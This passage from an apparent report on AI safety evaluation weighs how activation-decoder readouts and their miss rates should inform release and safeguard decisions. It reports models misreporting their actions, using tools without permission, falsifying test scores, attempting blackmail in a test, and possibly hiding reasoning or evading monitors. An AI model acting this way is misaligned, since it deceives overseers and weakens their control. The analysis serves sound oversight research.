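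Nanda thinks errors in J-lens vectors matter more when researchers edit activations than when they only read them. A J-lens vector matches the model's own concept imperfectly, so removing it removes only part of the concept, and a stronger edit also amplifies the mismatch. This limits how much a causal test can prove about a hit. For a high-stakes decision, a reviewer should also check whether the model's behavior confirms the hit.

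He sees reading a model's activations as a complement and backup to reading its written reasoning. Monitoring the written reasoning is useful because today's models need to write down intermediate steps to solve the hardest problems. As models become able to do more between one token and the next, they could leave the most worrying steps out of the text. Decoders would then be more valuable, but their misses would also be more dangerous, because the missed steps could no longer be caught in the written reasoning.

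### What each decision needs

The table applies the threshold to seven decisions, starting with the one where a mistake would do the least harm. It assumes a search with few false alarms and many misses, like those described so far.

| Decision | What a hit contributes | What a clean record contributes | What else the decision needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a transcript to review | Usually enough by itself | A reason to read other transcripts first | A random sample of transcripts without hits |
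| Block an action | A reason to examine the action immediately | Almost nothing | Evidence from the action, such as a missing invoice or a network log |
| Delay a release | A specific fault to test for, and grounds for a short delay if the hit survives its controls | No reason to shorten the planned tests | Tests that show whether the fault affects behaviour |
| Release with other safeguards kept | Behaviours for those safeguards to watch for | Modest support | Evidence that the safeguards work and don't fail together |
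| Widen access | A reason to wait or to exclude the affected tasks | Modest support, for uses like those in the search | Experience from limited access, and a way to withdraw it |
| Remove a safeguard | A strong reason to keep it | Too little, unless another safeguard covers most of the same harm | A measured miss rate, and a count of what the safeguard still catches |
| Declare the model free of hidden goals | Evidence against the claim | Far too little | A method with a very low miss rate for faults nobody has thought of |

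A hit justifies a short delay more easily than a cancelled release because a delay does much less damage. If a harmful disposition in a released model would do 1,000 times as much damage as a week's delay, a 2% probability of one is more than enough to justify the delay. Cancelling the model might do 100 times as much damage as the delay, which would put the threshold for cancelling at 9%. The week should therefore be spent on tests that could move the probability clearly above or below 9%.

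OpenAI based its September 2026 decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra on the model's behaviour. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes pushed ahead with tasks or turned to outside tools without permission. A decoder could have helped to explain such results, but once tests show that a model misreports its actions, a developer can justify holding it back without finding the word "deception" in a readout.

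An earlier slowdown also had external reasons. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks in August to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. The pause followed the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities.

Anthropic's closest published example of a readout informing a release decision comes from transcripts of its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which "manipulation" appeared in the decoded activations as the model falsified scores. The readout made the model's act easier to interpret, but the altered score file could have been found without it. The example shows that a decoder can be useful on audit transcripts, but not that a readout has changed a release decision.

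Readouts could also affect a release by changing how much a developer trusts its other tests. If "fake" and "fictional" appear while a model is passing a test of its ethics, the pass is weaker evidence about how it would behave in real use. In the blackmail test, the model attempted blackmail only after the researchers removed such words. Nanda cautions that the removal may partly work by stopping the model from saying it is in a test, since a model that has said so is more likely to behave accordingly. He still expects some real effect, because the original model never attempted blackmail even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

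On September 29, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement-learning runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they call on developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set thresholds at which this would block progress. A J-lens score for words like "fictional" could be one input. If the score missed test-awareness, the model would look safer than it is, as with a miss on most watch-lists, but its other test results would also look more trustworthy than they are. A record that shows no test-awareness therefore needs particularly careful checking.

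Giving a small group of users access to a model can reveal faults that no one knew to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't covered, so the company paused access. It used the failures to build new evaluations, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. A clean decoding record from before that period would have covered only the situations in the old evaluations. The failures also gave the company natural cases with a known fault, which decoding studies often lack. A reviewer could run the decoder on such cases to measure its sensitivity before relying on it for the next expansion of access.

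OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a broader policy of combining safeguards so that no single one has to work every time. The company says the Hugging Face incident showed that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models. It relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access to the world. It requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Under a policy like this, a decoder with a high miss rate can still be worth having if it sometimes catches what the other safeguards miss.

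Better evidence than a decoding record is easiest to find when the decision is whether to remove a safeguard. To show with the decoder that fewer than 0.1% of ledgers omit an invoice, the bookkeeping company would need about 14,000 independent transcripts without a confirmed hit, because the decoder's sensitivity might be as low as 22% on the earlier planted test. If the company's hand check catches nearly every omission, 3,000 checked ledgers without one would give the same limit. The hand check also works equally well whether the model planned the omission or left the invoice out by habit.

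### Safety cases and hidden goals

A count of this kind can't support a claim that a model has no hidden goals, because the harm may not have happened yet. Such a claim fits naturally in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer making a safety case has to explain why each piece of evidence supports the conclusion, and so would have to state what a clean decoding record is supposed to prove.

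According to The Indian Express, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as they are for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not deployment of the finished model.

The model itself could interfere with the evidence. In its work on safety cases, Anthropic considers a hypothetical model whose developers can't rule out that it could hide its capabilities in tests or undermine monitoring. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence for such a model, so there is more reason to look at its activations. But the developers would also need to show that the decoder works on a model that might be trying to evade it, and they can't show that with a miss rate measured on cooperative models.

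An assessment that began in November 2026 breaks the problem into smaller parts. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations to assess its models and safeguards from within the company. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

1. Training did not give the model incentives to subvert its developers' intentions.
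2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion don't bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

A clean decoding record bears most directly on the third claim, but how strongly it supports that claim depends on the fourth, about the search's sensitivity. If the search would detect the reasoning only 40% of the time, finding none leaves the third claim largely unsettled. The first claim is useful because it doesn't depend on any search of the model's activations. Evidence about the training process can lower the probability of a hidden goal before the decoder runs, so a clean record needs to supply less of the evidence.

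Another of the four, Goodfire, specializes in interpretability and will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. This is a good use for a decoder with a high miss rate, because a developer can compare each version of the model with the previous one, investigate a new decoded word as soon as it appears, and still easily change the training if they find a fault. To certify that the finished model has no hidden goals, the developer would need a decoder that missed nothing.

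### How to report a clean record

A report on the bookkeeping model could contain this sentence: "Interpretability analysis of 10,000 transcripts found no fraudulent intent, confirming that the model can run without ledger checks." A reader can't tell from the sample size what the search looked for or how often it would have found it. "Fraudulent intent" is also much broader than a list of words, and "confirming" presents a limited search as enough reason to remove the ledger checks.

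The coverage statement described earlier belongs beside the result, but readers may see only one sentence, so that sentence should include the measured miss rate and the decision. If the search and the human review together caught 8 of 20 varied planted omissions, the cautious limit calculated earlier for 10,000 independent transcripts applies. Up to 0.14% of them could be harmful, which is above the 0.1% threshold. A better sentence would be:

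> "We searched the decoded activations from 10,000 English bookkeeping requests for 60 fraud-related words, and no hit survived review. The same procedure missed 12 of 20 planted omissions, so the model could still be hiding an invoice in about 1 request in 700, or more often if natural faults are harder to detect. We are therefore keeping the ledger checks."
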